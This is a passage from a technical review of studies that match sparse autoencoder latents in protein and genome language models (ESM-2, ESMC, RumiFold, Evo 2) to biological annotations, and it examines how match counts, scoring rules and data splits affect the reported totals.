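GO labels have no positions, so the training does not control where in the protein a reserved latent is active. The latent for "iron ion binding" is strongly active across a TonB-dependent receptor that takes up iron. The latent for "sodium ion transport" is active on membrane-spanning helices, which Liu and colleagues suggest may play a crucial role in moving sodium. The activations would look much the same if this latent responded to membrane proteins in general, which is plausible because water-repellent segments predict transport well.

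### Predicting enzyme classes from ESMC latents

In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) predicted EC numbers using latents from ESMC, a newer protein language model. They used the 6-billion-parameter version, whose published dictionary has 16,384 latents, 64 of which are active at each residue.

An EC number has four levels, from one of seven broad classes down to a particular reaction. Hu and colleagues predicted the third level for 4,868 bacterial and archaeal enzymes in 161 subclasses. They averaged each latent over the protein and also made a binary version, which counts the 64 latents with the highest averages as active. The binary version favours latents that are active over long stretches, so a latent for two catalytic residues would seldom be among the 64, even if those residues carry out the reaction.

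They trained a logistic regression on 3,894 enzymes and tested it on the other 974. The regression learns from EC labels, although they describe the method as free of task-specific training. They compared it with a regression on three-letter sequence fragments and with BLASTp, the standard search for similar proteins.

| Input or method | Correct subclass ranked first | Correct subclass in the top five |
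|---|---|---|
| Three-letter fragments | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| 64 latents, yes or no | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| Mean activations | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Both latent versions together | 85.6% | 90.5% |

BLASTp found no similar training protein for 123 of the test enzymes, and each of these counts as an error. When it did find one, its top prediction was right 92% of the time. The yes-or-no latents add most for the 123 enzymes without a match, where BLASTp makes no prediction. They put the correct subclass in the top five for 62.1% of these enzymes.

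For enzymes with a BLASTp match, Hu and colleagues' overall figures imply a top-five accuracy of about 92% for the yes-or-no latents and 95% for BLASTp. Their breakdown by sequence similarity is inconsistent with this, implying only about 71% for the latents on the same enzymes. BLASTp is more accurate by either calculation.

In a harder test, Hu and colleagues removed one subclass at a time from training and predicted which of the seven broad classes its members belong to. Predictions from the latents were correct in 47.7% of cases, compared with 26.6% for the three-letter fragments. The paper gives the chance level as 14.3%, which assumes guessing evenly among the seven classes, but always choosing hydrolases, the largest class, would be correct for about 23% of the whole dataset. The fragments barely exceeded that figure, while the latents clearly did. Accuracy ranged from 68.3% for hydrolases,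 which break bonds using water, to 22.6% for isomerases, which rearrange a molecule.

The classifier can succeed without individual latents matching enzyme classes. Hu and colleagues measured the mutual information between each latent and class membership, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about membership from knowing the latent's value. The best latent for hydrolases had a value of 0.025, roughly 5% of the total uncertainty about whether an enzyme in this dataset is a hydrolase (about 0.53 in the same units). For translocases, which move substances across membranes, the best latent removes about 21% of the uncertainty. Hydrolases include many unrelated families, and a latent specific to one family can identify only a small part of the class.

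The biological explanations are the least well supported part of the study. GPT-5, a language model, wrote the descriptions of all 16,384 latents, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some may be wrong or too simple. The description of the top hydrolase latent mentions the catalytic triad, three residues that work together in many of these enzymes. This is plausible, but the prediction test scored only the EC numbers, so its accuracy is not evidence that the descriptions are correct.

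## How many latents match a concept in protein models

After scoring every latent against every concept, researchers usually summarize the scores as a total. Published totals for protein models range from about a hundred latents to more than 2,500, but researchers don't all count the same thing.

### Counting concepts and counting latents

To measure how much of a database the latents cover, researchers find the best latent for each concept and count the concepts whose best match scores above a cut-off. This count can't exceed the number of concepts in the label set. To measure how much of the dictionary known biology can explain, they find the best concept for each latent and count the latents whose best match scores above the cut-off. This count can't exceed the size of the dictionary. Some studies instead count every latent–concept pair above the cut-off, which can give a larger number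 than either method.

In an invented example, a dictionary of 10 latents is scored against four concepts: "Protein kinase", "CBS 1", "CBS 2" and "SH3". Five latents match "Protein kinase", a sixth matches both CBS concepts, and the other four match nothing. A larger dictionary adds 10 more latents, all matching "Protein kinase".

| | 10 latents | 20 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with a match | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
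| Latents with a match | 6 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| Pairs | 7 | 17 |

The share of latents with a match rises from 60% to 80%, although the larger dictionary covers no new concepts. The way concepts are labeled can also change the totals. Merging "CBS 1" and "CBS 2" into one concept would lower the number of matched concepts and the number of pairs by one each, but would not change the number of matched latents.

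### The totals for the smallest ESM-2 model

Simon and Zou measured matches between latents and concepts in two ways for ESM-2 8M, which has 8 million parameters. They chose matches on 25,000 validation proteins and checked them on 25,000 test proteins. For each of the 433 concepts, they took the latent with the highest validation F1 and reported its test F1. They also counted how many of the latent–concept pairs with a validation F1 above 0.5 stayed above 0.5 on the test proteins. They computed F1 using domain-adjusted recall and the best of five activation thresholds.

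| | Latents | Neurons | Latents of a model with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 10,240 | 320 | 10,240 |
| Most matches in any layer | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
| Concepts with a match | 143 | 15 | 0 |

The control with shuffled weights had the same number of latents, so dictionary size alone doesn't explain the matches. There were fewer control training runs to choose from, six per layer instead of 20, but this can hardly explain the gap between 0 and 2,548.

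Latents have 55 times as many matches as neurons, but there are also 32 times as many latents. In the best layer, the latent matches are equal to about 25% of the number of latents, and the neuron matches to 14% of the number of neurons, a ratio of 1.7. The number of concepts matched, 143 for latents and 15 for neurons, is better evidence for Simon and Zou's view that ESM-2 stores most concepts in superposition, because repeated latents for the same concept can't raise it. However, each concept is compared with 10,240 latents and only 320 neurons, which gives it more chances of a good match among the latents. Testing a dictionary of 10,240 random directions in the trained model's activation space would have shown how much of the difference comes from dictionary size.

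The 143 matched concepts are a total across all six layers. Simon and Zou's abstract gives this number next to the per-layer count of latents, but their appendix lists the concepts with a match in any layer, and that list has 143 entries. The dictionaries for all six layers together therefore cover about a third of the 433 concepts.

Of the 143 concepts, 97 are domains, 19 are regions of interest and 10 are short motifs. The remaining 17 include four zinc-finger concepts and three kinds of active site. Five domains appear twice as numbered copies, so merging them would leave 138 concepts. None of the 143 comes from Swiss-Prot's binding-site field, although Simon and Zou give binding sites as an example of what the latents capture. Some latents, such as those active in protein kinases, do respond to binding sites, but the label they match is a domain. Fourteen of the 143 concepts also have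 a matching neuron, and the latents match nearly every concept that the neurons do.

### Latents or pairs

It's unclear whether 2,548 is a number of latents or a number of pairs. Simon and Zou call it a number of latents in the abstract and in a figure caption, but their methods describe a count of pairs. They also write that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of latents across layers. That would be fewer than 2,048 of the 10,240 latents in a layer, whereas 2,548 is 25%. (The results section gives the dictionary size as 10,420, apparently with two digits swapped, which barely changes the percentage.)

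If 2,548 counts latent-concept pairs, it is consistent with the 20% figure as long as matched latents have at least 1.24 concepts each on average. This is plausible because one latent can match both "CBS 1" and "CBS 2", or both "RING-type" and the zinc-finger category "any". If 2,548 counts latents, the 20% must be an average over layers, with 25% in the best layer and much lower percentages in others. The published figures fit either reading, so "2,548 matches in the best layer" is the safest description.

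Layer 4 supplies most of the examples in Simon and Zou's paper, but it may not be the best layer. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, noticed that more latents seem to pass the cut-off in layer 5.

A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 latents instead of 2,548, with the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts. Simon and Zou have since published the work in *Nature Methods*, and the lower figure may come from that version. But 2,309 is 22.5% of 10,240, which still conflicts with the 20%.

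These totals shouldn't be applied to larger versions of ESM-2. InterPLM's *Sparse Autoencoders for ESM-2 (650M)* describes dictionaries for the version with 650 million parameters, which has 1,280 neurons per layer. These dictionaries also have 10,240 latents, but 8 per neuron instead of 32, so the same number of matches would not mean the same thing.

### What a random split leaves open

Checking latent-concept pairs on the test proteins helps rule out pairs that passed on the validation proteins by luck. It is less effective at ruling out pairs that hold only within one protein family, because a random split can put relatives in both halves. If a protein has m relatives in the sample, the probability that at least one lands in the other half is 1 − 0.5^m, which is 50% for one relative and 97% for five.

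Suppose a concept has 24 regions in the whole sample, of which 20 are in the same protein from related bacteria and four are in unrelated proteins. A latent is active only within the 20 related regions. A random split puts about 10 of the 20 and two of the four in each half, so the latent has a precision of 1, a recall of 10/12 and an F1 of 0.91 in both halves, and it counts as a match for the concept. If all 20 related regions had to stay in the same half, the latent would be active in none of the concept's regions in the other half, and its F1 there would be 0.

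Related proteins are usually a bigger problem for a trained classifier than for a latent, because the classifier can memorise labels. A latent's activations are fixed before anyone looks at the labels, and the researcher chooses only the latent and the threshold. Even so, 20 near-copies of one protein can look like 20 independent successes.

The remedy is to split the data by sequence identity, as Yu and Olson did. *From conservation scores to language models* describes this kind of split as the gold standard for validating machine learning in biology.

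Simon and Zou used a latent to find a Nudix box in a protein that had no Nudix box annotation in Swiss-Prot. The PREreview reviewers asked why the annotation was missing and whether a BLAST search for related proteins would have found the Nudix box. If so, biologists could have filled the gap without the latent, though it would still be informative about ESM-2.

### Several latents for one concept

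The 2,548 matches cover at most 143 concepts, so matched concepts in the best layer have an average of at least about 18 latents each. This holds whether the 2,548 matches are latents or latent-concept pairs, because every matched latent forms at least one pair.

One example is the cluster of three kinase latents, each active on a different part of the binding site. Simon and Zou found that each latent's activation was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is its own maximum, in the proteins where the other two reach their maximum. The three therefore seem to activate on different parts of the site in similar kinases, rather than each on a different type of kinase. If all three pass the cut-off against "Protein kinase", they add three latents and three pairs to the totals but only one concept.

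Domain-adjusted recall makes it much easier for many latents to match the same domain. When recall is counted per residue, a latent can have an F1 above 0.5 only if it is active on more than a third of the labelled residues, so at most two latents could match the same domain without overlapping. When recall is counted per region, a domain of 180 residues could in principle have 180 matching latents, each active on a different residue and each with an F1 of 1. The adjustment scores latents fairly when they are active on only a small part of a domain, but it also means that a few well-annotated domains can account for much of the total number of matching latents.

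Counting the repeats is reasonable if the aim is to find how many latents have a known counterpart. The three kinase latents carry different information, and someone studying the binding site would want all of them. But a rising total may only mean that a dictionary divides the same domains more finely.

A similar cluster can also add nothing to the total. Simon and Zou found three latents that are active at specific sites in glycosyltransferases, but none of the three matches a Swiss-Prot concept. One of them is barely active in the proteins that most strongly activate the other two, so it may respond to a different type of glycosyltransferase.

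A latent that doesn't match a Swiss-Prot concept can still be easy to describe. Simon and Zou had Claude write descriptions of 1,200 randomly selected latents, then use them to predict how strongly each latent would activate on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and measured activation was 0.72. The accuracy of these predictions was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how well the latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept. One latent, f/8386, activates on a helix built from six-residue repeats, which Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate and which appears in proteins with quite different functions.

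This evidence is limited because the sample left out latents that rarely reach high activations, and because Claude could also use the database's information about each protein when making predictions.

### A larger model and nested dictionaries

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang applied the same scoring to the 8-million- and 3-billion-parameter versions of ESM-2. They compared two kinds of dictionary. One keeps only the largest activations. The other, a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, arranges its latents in nested groups, and each group, from the smallest up to the full dictionary, has to reconstruct the vector on its own. This pushes the innermost latents towards general patterns and leaves details to the others.

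All four dictionaries had 20,480 latents, of which about 100 were active at each residue. The label set had 476 concepts, and a match again needed an F1 above 0.5.

| | 8M, Matryoshka | 8M, largest activations | 3B, Matryoshka | 3B, largest activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 287 | 844 | 2,677 | 2,461 |
| Concepts with a match | 72 | 95 | 233 | 233 |
| Pairs per matched concept | 4.0 | 8.9 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
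| Domains with a match, of 256 | 50 | 72 | 193 | 195 |
| Motifs with a match, of 37 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

For the 8M model, the ordinary dictionary has almost three times as many pairs as the Matryoshka dictionary but covers only a third more concepts. For the 3B model, the two dictionaries cover the same number of concepts.

The models differ clearly in both totals. The 3B model's best latent scores higher than the 8M model's for about 400 of the 476 concepts, by 0.25 on average. Most of the 3B model's additional matches are domains. About three quarters of the domain concepts have a match in the 3B model, compared with 18% of all other concepts. The breakdown also implies that none of the four dictionaries has a match for the 98 concepts outside the domains, regions, motifs, zinc fingers, targeting peptides and a small mixed category.

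The larger model may well have learned far more biology, but the dictionaries were not equally sparse relative to the models. Each vector has 320 values in the 8M model and 2,560 in the 3B model, so 100 active latents are equivalent to 31% of the vector's length in the 8M model and 4% in the 3B model. The limit of 100 therefore constrained the 8M dictionary less, which may have made its latents less specific and lowered its scores. Parsan, Yang and Yang acknowledge that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different latents, so part of the difference between 72 and 95 concepts could come from the particular training runs.

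Simon and Zou's results show how much the set-up matters. For the same 8M model, they report up to 2,548 matches in one layer, three to nine times as many as Parsan, Yang and Yang, from half as many latents. They trained 20 autoencoders per layer and kept the one with the best F1 scores, used an L1 penalty instead of a fixed number of active latents, and scored a slightly different set of concepts. Their total of 143 concepts also combines six layers. Comparing the 8M and 3B models within one paper suggests a large gain from making the model 375 times larger. This comparison is more trustworthy than the one across the two papers, which shows almost identical numbers of matches, because it used the same label set, dictionary size and scoring for both models.

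### Short motifs and structural domains

*MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* uses the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and a dictionary of 40,960 latents. Hou, Liu and Shen added a smoothness penalty to the training, based on the difference between the activations at each residue and the most similar activations among the next three residues. Latents then tend to be active over short runs of residues, which suits motif detection.

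They counted a latent as matching a motif if its AUROC was above 0.9. This gave 322 pairs between 114 of the 270 motifs and 146 latents. The repeats run in both directions:

- Of the 114 matched motifs, 47 have one latent and 67 have several.
- Of the 146 matched latents, 91 match one motif and 55 match several. These 55 account for 231 of the 322 pairs.

The latent that matches 17 motifs at the end of the protein chain counts as 17 pairs but only one latent. If it responds to something more general than the motifs, the 17 pairs overstate how many specific motifs the dictionary has separated.

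About 0.4% of the latents match a motif, in large part because the database has only a few hundred curated motifs. Hou and colleagues found 6,421 latents that are active on runs of 5 to 30 residues, the length they expect of a motif. Some of the unmatched latents may represent motifs that nobody has catalogued, and some may not correspond to any function. About 400 latents, for example, are active almost exclusively on one type of amino acid.

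The team also tested 400 domains from CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by their structure. They lowered the cut-off to an AUROC of 0.8 and found 181 pairs between 105 domains and 106 latents. Repeats were less common here, as 71 of the 105 domains match only one latent and 84 of the 106 latents match only one domain. These domains have far fewer latents than the 18 or more per concept in Simon and Zou's best layer. One likely reason is that AUROC uses every labelled residue, so a latent active on only two residues of a long domain has an AUROC close to 0.5 and falls below the cut-off, while domain-adjusted F1 can give it a perfect score.

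### Labels that have to beat an untrained dictionary

*RumiFold* compares latents from before and after a language model processes a protein. The RumiFold model takes its input from ESMC, so the paper trains one dictionary on that input and two on the model's internal representation, one from before and one from after the model learned to predict Gene Ontology terms. Each dictionary has 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active at a time.

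The latents were scored on 100,000 proteins against 562 residue-level concepts and 8,714 protein-level concepts, such as families, enzyme classes and GO terms. A latent received a label only if it beat the untrained dictionary on held-out proteins. The percentages below exclude latents that are never active, and the other rows count concepts with a dedicated latent.

| | ESMC input | RumiFold before GO training | RumiFold after GO training | Untrained dictionary |
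|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with a label | 21.3% | 13.6% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| Domains, repeats and motifs, of 179 | 37 | 50 | 64 | – |
| Binding sites, of 141 | 17 | 32 | 35 | – |
| Active sites, of 69 | 7 | 13 | 19 | – |

ESMC has a larger share of labelled latents than RumiFold after GO training, but it has dedicated latents for fewer of the 389 concepts in the lower rows (61, compared with 118 for RumiFold). Most of ESMC's labelled latents detect protein families, and many may detect the same families.

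The rule labelled 1.1% of the untrained dictionary's latents, which is a useful estimate of how often it gives a label by chance. If it did so at the same rate in the trained dictionaries, chance labels would make up about 8% of the labels in the final RumiFold and 5% of those in ESMC. Removing them would not change the ranking by labelled latents.

When the team replaced the final RumiFold model's internal representation with the dictionary's reconstruction, the F1 of its predicted GO terms fell only from 0.781 to 0.774. A low share of labelled latents therefore doesn't mean that the dictionary missed what the model uses. Unlabelled latents may contribute to those predictions, but the team did not switch off or add any individual latent, so these results don't show which latents matter.

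*RumiFold* concludes that learning to fold proteins adds latents for functional sites, and that most of the increase appears before GO training. For binding sites, 15 of the 18 additional concepts appear by then. For active sites, only six of 12 do, so learning GO terms may have contributed as much as learning to fold.

Another reason for caution is that the ESMC dictionary uses the encoder's final layer, which the team found to be the weakest of the layers they tested for looking up protein functions. A dictionary for an earlier layer might have more latents for active sites and so narrow the gap. The comparison still shows what RumiFold adds to the input it receives.

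RumiFold's advantage in finding active sites may also depend on having related enzymes in the training set. In a separate test, the team trained probes to find these sites, using activations from ESMC and from a version of RumiFold trained only to fold. On two ways of splitting the proteins, the RumiFold probes had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than the ESMC probes (0.79 against 0.71, and 0.92 against 0.86). When the test proteins came from families absent from the training set, both scored poorly and ESMC was ahead, at 0.15 against 0.10. The probes used whole activation vectors, so this is only indirect evidence about the dedicated latents.

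### Why the totals cannot be ranked

The table includes the residue-level studies and *RumiFold*, which mixes residue-level and protein-level labels. It omits studies that match latents only to whole proteins, such as those by Adams and colleagues, Gujral and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, because they would add another unit.

| Study and model | Latents in dictionary | Concepts | Rule for a match | Result |
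|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou, ESM-2 8M | 10,240 per layer | 433 from Swiss-Prot | Domain-adjusted F1 above 0.5 on validation and test proteins | Up to 2,548 matches in a layer; 143 concepts over six layers |
| Parsan, Yang and Yang, ESM-2 8M | 20,480 | 476 from Swiss-Prot | Domain-adjusted F1 above 0.5 | 287 or 844 pairs; 72 or 95 concepts |
| Parsan, Yang and Yang, ESM-2 3B | 20,480 | 476 from Swiss-Prot | Domain-adjusted F1 above 0.5 | 2,677 or 2,461 pairs; 233 concepts |
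| Hou and colleagues, ESM-2 650M | 40,960 | 270 short motifs | AUROC above 0.9 | 322 pairs; 146 latents; 114 motifs |
| Hou and colleagues, ESM-2 650M | 40,960 | 400 CATH domains | AUROC above 0.8 | 181 pairs; 106 latents; 105 domains |
| *RumiFold*, ESMC input | 16,384 | 562 per residue, 8,714 per protein | Better than an untrained dictionary on held-out proteins | 21.3% of latents; 61 of 389 selected concepts |
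| *RumiFold*, final model | 16,384 | 562 per residue, 8,714 per protein | Better than an untrained dictionary on held-out proteins | 13.7% of latents; 118 of 389 selected concepts |

Expressing every result as a share of latents would not make the rows comparable, because the label sets differ so much in size. A latent for an enzyme family cannot match any of 270 short motifs but may match several of 8,714 protein-level concepts. The 0.4% of latents that match a motif and the 13.7% that have a label in RumiFold are therefore weak evidence of which dictionary is easier to interpret.

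The share of concepts matched by a latent counts each concept once, even if several latents match it. This share is 33% for Simon and Zou, 49% for the 3B model, 42% for motifs and 30% for the final RumiFold. It depends on which concepts researchers choose to include. Simon and Zou dropped concepts with few examples, and a stricter filter would remove more of the rare ones, which could raise or lower the share depending on how well latents match them.

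A latent can also score well under one rule and poorly under another. A latent active on 90% of a concept's residues and 10% of all others has an AUROC of 0.9, which is the cut-off for motifs. If the concept covers 1% of residues, the latent's F1 with recall counted per residue is only 0.15, far below the cut-off of 0.5 in the Swiss-Prot studies. A latent active on one residue of every 180-residue domain and nowhere else has a domain-adjusted F1 of 1 but an AUROC barely above 0.5. Changing the rule can therefore change which latents match, even when the model, dictionary and labels stay the same.

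## How Evo 2's latents were matched to genome annotations

Brixi and colleagues chose a concept first, such as "intron", and then searched Evo 2's dictionary for the latent that fitted it best, rather than scoring every latent against every concept and counting the matches. Starting from a genome annotation helps because even an expert can't tell what most DNA does by reading the letters, so looking at the places where a latent is most active seldom reveals what it responds to.

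### Labels on a chromosome

Genome annotations are intervals on a chromosome. As with proteins, each concept becomes a row of zeros and ones, but the row for the *E. coli* chromosome is 4.6 million positions long.

A gene can lie on either of DNA's two strands. Evo 2 processes one strand in one direction, so a gene on the opposite strand appears in reverse and in complementary letters. This makes the input sequences quite different, and Brixi and colleagues show separate latents for genes on the plus and minus strands.

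Most positions carry no label for most concepts. For example, less than 2% of the human genome codes for protein, but genes cover most of a bacterial chromosome. For *E. coli*, Brixi and colleagues labelled a base "intergenic" if RefSeq did not annotate it as part of a protein-coding gene, a tRNA or an rRNA (two kinds of RNA that cells use to make proteins). Bases in an unannotated gene therefore get a false positive label for "intergenic", whereas a missing annotation in Swiss-Prot only creates a false negative label.

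Concepts also vary far more in length in genomes than in proteins. The end of an exon is a single base, and the DNA motif that a regulatory protein binds is often about 10 bases long. A prophage, which is viral DNA inserted into a bacterial chromosome, can be tens of thousands of bases long.

### The dictionary

The team used the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, from a stage of training when it could process 262,144 nucleotides at once. They took the vectors after layer 26 of 32, which have 4,096 values per nucleotide, and trained a dictionary of 32,768 latents on them, or eight per value. The BatchTopK sparsity rule kept an average of 64 latents active per nucleotide.

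*Interpreting Evo 2* (2025), a post by Goodfire, the company that worked with the Evo 2 team on the dictionaries, explains these choices. The researchers tried several layers and focused on layer 26 because its latents looked the most biologically interesting at first inspection. They also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on that layer, but BatchTopK had a lower training loss and its latents seemed just as clear.

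The training set was 1 billion nucleotides, half from bacteria and archaea and half from eukaryotes. Brixi and colleagues sampled the first half from 2,752 complete genomes and the second only from gene-rich regions of 16 species, including humans, rice and yeast. The dictionary may therefore have few latents for sequences far from any gene. They also trained a second dictionary in the same way, using only the eukaryotic data.

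With 64 of 32,768 latents active, the average latent is active on about 0.2% of positions. The table shows how often a latent that activates at random at this rate would activate on at least one base of a region.

| Region | Length in bases | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| End of an exon | 1 | 0.2% |
| Binding motif | 10 | 1.9% |
| Start of an exon, as Brixi and colleagues defined it | 25 | 4.8% |
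| The *xerC* gene | 897 | 83% |
| A prophage | 40,000 | almost 100% |

Domain-adjusted recall is therefore nearly meaningless for prophages and weak evidence for genes. For exons and introns, Brixi and colleagues counted individual bases instead.

### Contrastive feature search

The method they used to find candidates is called contrastive feature search. In its basic form, it has five steps:

1. Run the model and the dictionary on a stretch of DNA, which gives 32,768 activations for every base.
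2. Average each latent's activations over the bases inside the annotated regions.
3. Average them again over the bases outside.
4. Subtract the outside average from the inside average, and keep the latents with the largest differences.
5. Check each of these candidates by computing precision, recall and F1.

In an invented example, a stretch of bacterial DNA has 1,000 bases, of which 600 are coding, and three latents are active on it. The "bacterial DNA" latent has an activation of 5 on every base. The "coding" latent has an activation of 2 on 570 of the coding bases and 20 of the noncoding bases. The "rare codon" latent has an activation of 30 on 60 coding bases and is inactive elsewhere.

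| Latent | Average inside | Average outside | Difference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial DNA | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Coding | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.96 |
| Rare codon | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.18 |

The "bacterial DNA" latent ranks first by the inside average alone, although it carries no information about where the genes are. Subtracting the outside average gives it a difference of zero, because it is equally active on coding and non-coding bases. This works only if both sets of bases come from similar DNA. If the coding bases came from bacteria and the non-coding bases from humans, the latent would have a difference of 5 and rank first again.

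The F1 check is needed because the "rare codon" latent has the largest difference, due to a few very strong activations, but misses 90% of the coding bases. F1 alone would not be enough either, since the "bacterial DNA" latent's 0.75 is the score any latent would get by being active on every base in this stretch.

For exons and introns, Brixi and colleagues replaced the difference of averages with a weighted sum:

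score = Σ a_t (4m_t − 3)

Here a_t is the latent's activation at base t, and m_t is 1 if the base has the label and 0 if not. The score adds the activations on labelled bases and subtracts three times the activations on other bases, so it is positive only if more than three quarters of the latent's total activation falls on labelled bases. It is closer to a test of precision than the basic method is, but it still favours strong activations over broad coverage. The "rare codon" latent would rank first here too, with a score of 1,800 against 1,020 for the "coding" latent.

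### Which matches have a measured F1

Brixi and colleagues computed F1 for only five latents. For the others, they relied on average activations, correlations, resemblance to known motifs, or plots of selected regions.

| Latent | Source of the labels | Test data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding regions (f/15680), introns (f/28339), exon starts (f/1050), exon ends (f/25666) | Human reference annotation | 1,000 human genes | F1, counted by base |
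| Frameshifts and premature stops (f/24278, eukaryotic dictionary) | Mutations introduced by the team | 500 human sequences | F1, counted by mutation |
| Genes, intergenic DNA, tRNAs and rRNAs | RefSeq | *E. coli* genome | Average activations and a plot |
| Helices (f/28741) and sheets (f/22326) | DSSP on AlphaFold structures | *E. coli* genes | Correlations, average activations and plots |
| Prophages (f/19746) | geNomad and RefSeq | 100 genomes and *E. coli* | Average activations and plots |
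| Binding motifs | HOCOMOCO | 1,000 human promoters | Resemblance to known motifs |

The preprint gives the F1 scores in charts and not in its text.

### Exons and introns

Brixi and colleagues searched for these four latents in 50 exon-rich segments of human chromosome 1, each 8,192 bases long. They listed the 20 highest-scoring latents in each segment, found those that appeared most often, and chose one per concept by looking at where each latent was active. They then computed F1 on 1,000 human genes with at least five exons, counting any activation above zero as active.

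Two of the labels changed between the search and the test. In the search, the first 50 bases of an exon counted as its start and the last 50 as its end. In the test, the start was the first 25 bases, a length chosen to fit where the latent was active, and the end was only the last base. A latent that is active on exactly the first 25 bases has an F1 of 0.67 against the longer start label and 1 against the shorter one. The shorter label may well describe the latent better, but its F1 is partly a result of fitting the label to the latent. Choosing the length on one set of genes and computing F1 on another would have avoided this.

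The four scores also differ in difficulty, so a high F1 for exon ends would be much more impressive than the same F1 for introns. Introns make up most of a typical human gene, and if they cover 90% of the bases, a latent active everywhere has an F1 of 0.95. The exon-end label covers only one base per exon, so a latent active on that base and the next one has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, although a biologist would probably call it an excellent detector of exon ends.

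At the last base of an exon, Evo 2 has not yet processed any of the following intron, so the exon-end latent can depend only on the sequence up to that base. Its activity there suggests that the model can often predict the boundary before reaching it.

The latent for human coding regions is also active on bacterial genes, which have no introns. Brixi and colleagues suggest that the latent represents coding sequence in general.

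They also applied the four latents to the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data. They plotted the result for one gene, *PDK3*, but gave no score. The exon positions came from matching the gene to the African elephant's genome, which was in the training data. The plot is good evidence that the latents work on a close relative of a species Evo 2 was trained on, but little evidence of how well they would work on a distant one.

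### Damaging mutations

Inserting or deleting a single base in a gene shifts every codon after it. This frameshift usually ruins the protein. No database interval marks frameshifts, so Brixi and colleagues made their own labels by mutating human coding sequences. They compared each latent's average activation on the mutated and original sequences at 100 locations.

The Evo 2 team took the 20 latents that responded most to frameshifts and the 20 that responded most to premature stop codons, and kept those on both lists. They then removed any that also ranked in the top 20 for milder single-base mutations, which either change one amino acid or leave the protein unchanged. From the three latents that remained, they chose f/24278.

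This is the cleanest test in the study, because F1 was calculated on 500 sequences that were not used in the search. But the scoring was lenient, since a mutation counted as found if the latent was active anywhere in the next 100 bases. A latent active at random on 0.2% of bases would find 18% of mutations under this rule, so high recall is easier to achieve than in a test that scores each base separately.

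### Genes and protein structure in *E. coli*

For *E. coli*, Brixi and colleagues used contrastive search and also manually inspected latents with large total activations. They found latents for protein-coding genes, intergenic DNA, tRNAs and rRNAs, and reported each latent's average activation on each type of annotation across the genome.

As with enrichment tests, a latent can have a much higher average activation inside a rare concept than outside it and still have low precision. If tRNA genes cover 0.15% of a genome, a latent with an activation of 1 on all of their bases and on 1% of the other bases, and 0 elsewhere, has an average activation 100 times higher inside tRNA genes than outside, but a precision of only 0.13.

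The protein structure latents are more surprising, because the model takes only DNA as input. Brixi and colleagues ran DSSP on AlphaFold structures of *E. coli* proteins and mapped the helix and sheet labels back to the genes, at three bases per residue. For each latent, they correlated its activation with the labels within each gene, then chose the latents with the highest average correlations. The chart of average activations for these latents uses the same genome as the search, so it is not an independent test.

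The team also coloured predicted protein structures by activation. They first averaged the activations over each codon, smoothed them along the chain, and capped them at 0.2. The pictures show the latents matching helices and sheets in a few proteins, but the smoothing hides small errors and the cap hides differences among activations above 0.2.

### Binding motifs

Transcription factors are proteins that attach to short DNA motifs and switch genes on or off. Here Brixi and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from latents to concepts. They ran the model on 1,000 human promoters, defined as the 1,000 bases before a gene's transcription start site. For each latent active in at least 50 promoters, they cut out the 31 bases around every activation and discarded the most repetitive quarter of these sequences.

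Lining up the remaining windows shows which bases recur at each position. The information content of a position is 2 − H, where H is the Shannon entropy of the four base frequencies. It is 2 bits if every window has the same base there and 0 if all four are equally common. The team ranked latents by the sharpness and height of their peaks in information content, selected some by eye, and compared their motifs with HOCOMOCO, a collection of known binding motifs.

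The selected motifs closely resemble known ones, which shows that some latents respond to sequences that transcription factors could bind. It doesn't show how many of the known binding sites these latents find (recall) or how often they are active elsewhere (precision). Many copies of a motif in the genome are never bound, so even a perfect motif detector could have low precision against experimentally confirmed sites.

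### The prophage latent

To find a latent for prophages, Brixi and colleagues randomly sampled 100 genomes from GTDB, a catalogue of bacterial and archaeal genomes. They searched windows of 100,000 bases, each centred on a region that the program geNomad had identified as viral. The windows included bacterial DNA on either side, so a latent for the host's DNA would cancel out. The latent with the largest difference was f/19746.

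They then compared its average activation in prophages with its average in bacterial regions of the same length from the same genomes. This matching is sensible, but the comparison used the same number of randomly chosen GTDB genomes as the search, and the preprint describes no separate test set. (The next section covers a later test of f/19746.)

In *E. coli*, the latent is active on prophages annotated in RefSeq, including CPZ-55. For the whole-genome plot, the team set an activation to zero if neither neighbouring base was active. This makes the prophages easier to see but also removes isolated activations elsewhere, which would count as false positives in a score.

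Some activity fell outside the regions that geNomad had marked. Brixi and colleagues examined the three strongest cases and found genes typical of prophages, such as integrases, which insert viral DNA into a chromosome. These may be prophages that geNomad missed. But some related genes have ordinary functions in bacteria, including *xerC*, whose protein has an integrase catalytic domain.

#### Activity on CRISPR spacers

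The latent is also active in a CRISPR array, part of a defence system in which bacteria store short pieces of DNA from past invaders. These pieces, called spacers, sit between copies of a short repeat. Many spacers come from viruses, so the latent may be responding to their viral DNA. Brixi and colleagues tested this by altering the sequence of the *E. coli* array.

| Change to the array | Effect on the latent |
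|---|---|
| Scramble every spacer | Still active on the spacers |
| Replace all repeats with one scrambled sequence | Inactive on the first two spacers |
| Replace each repeat with a different scrambled sequence | The pattern disappears |

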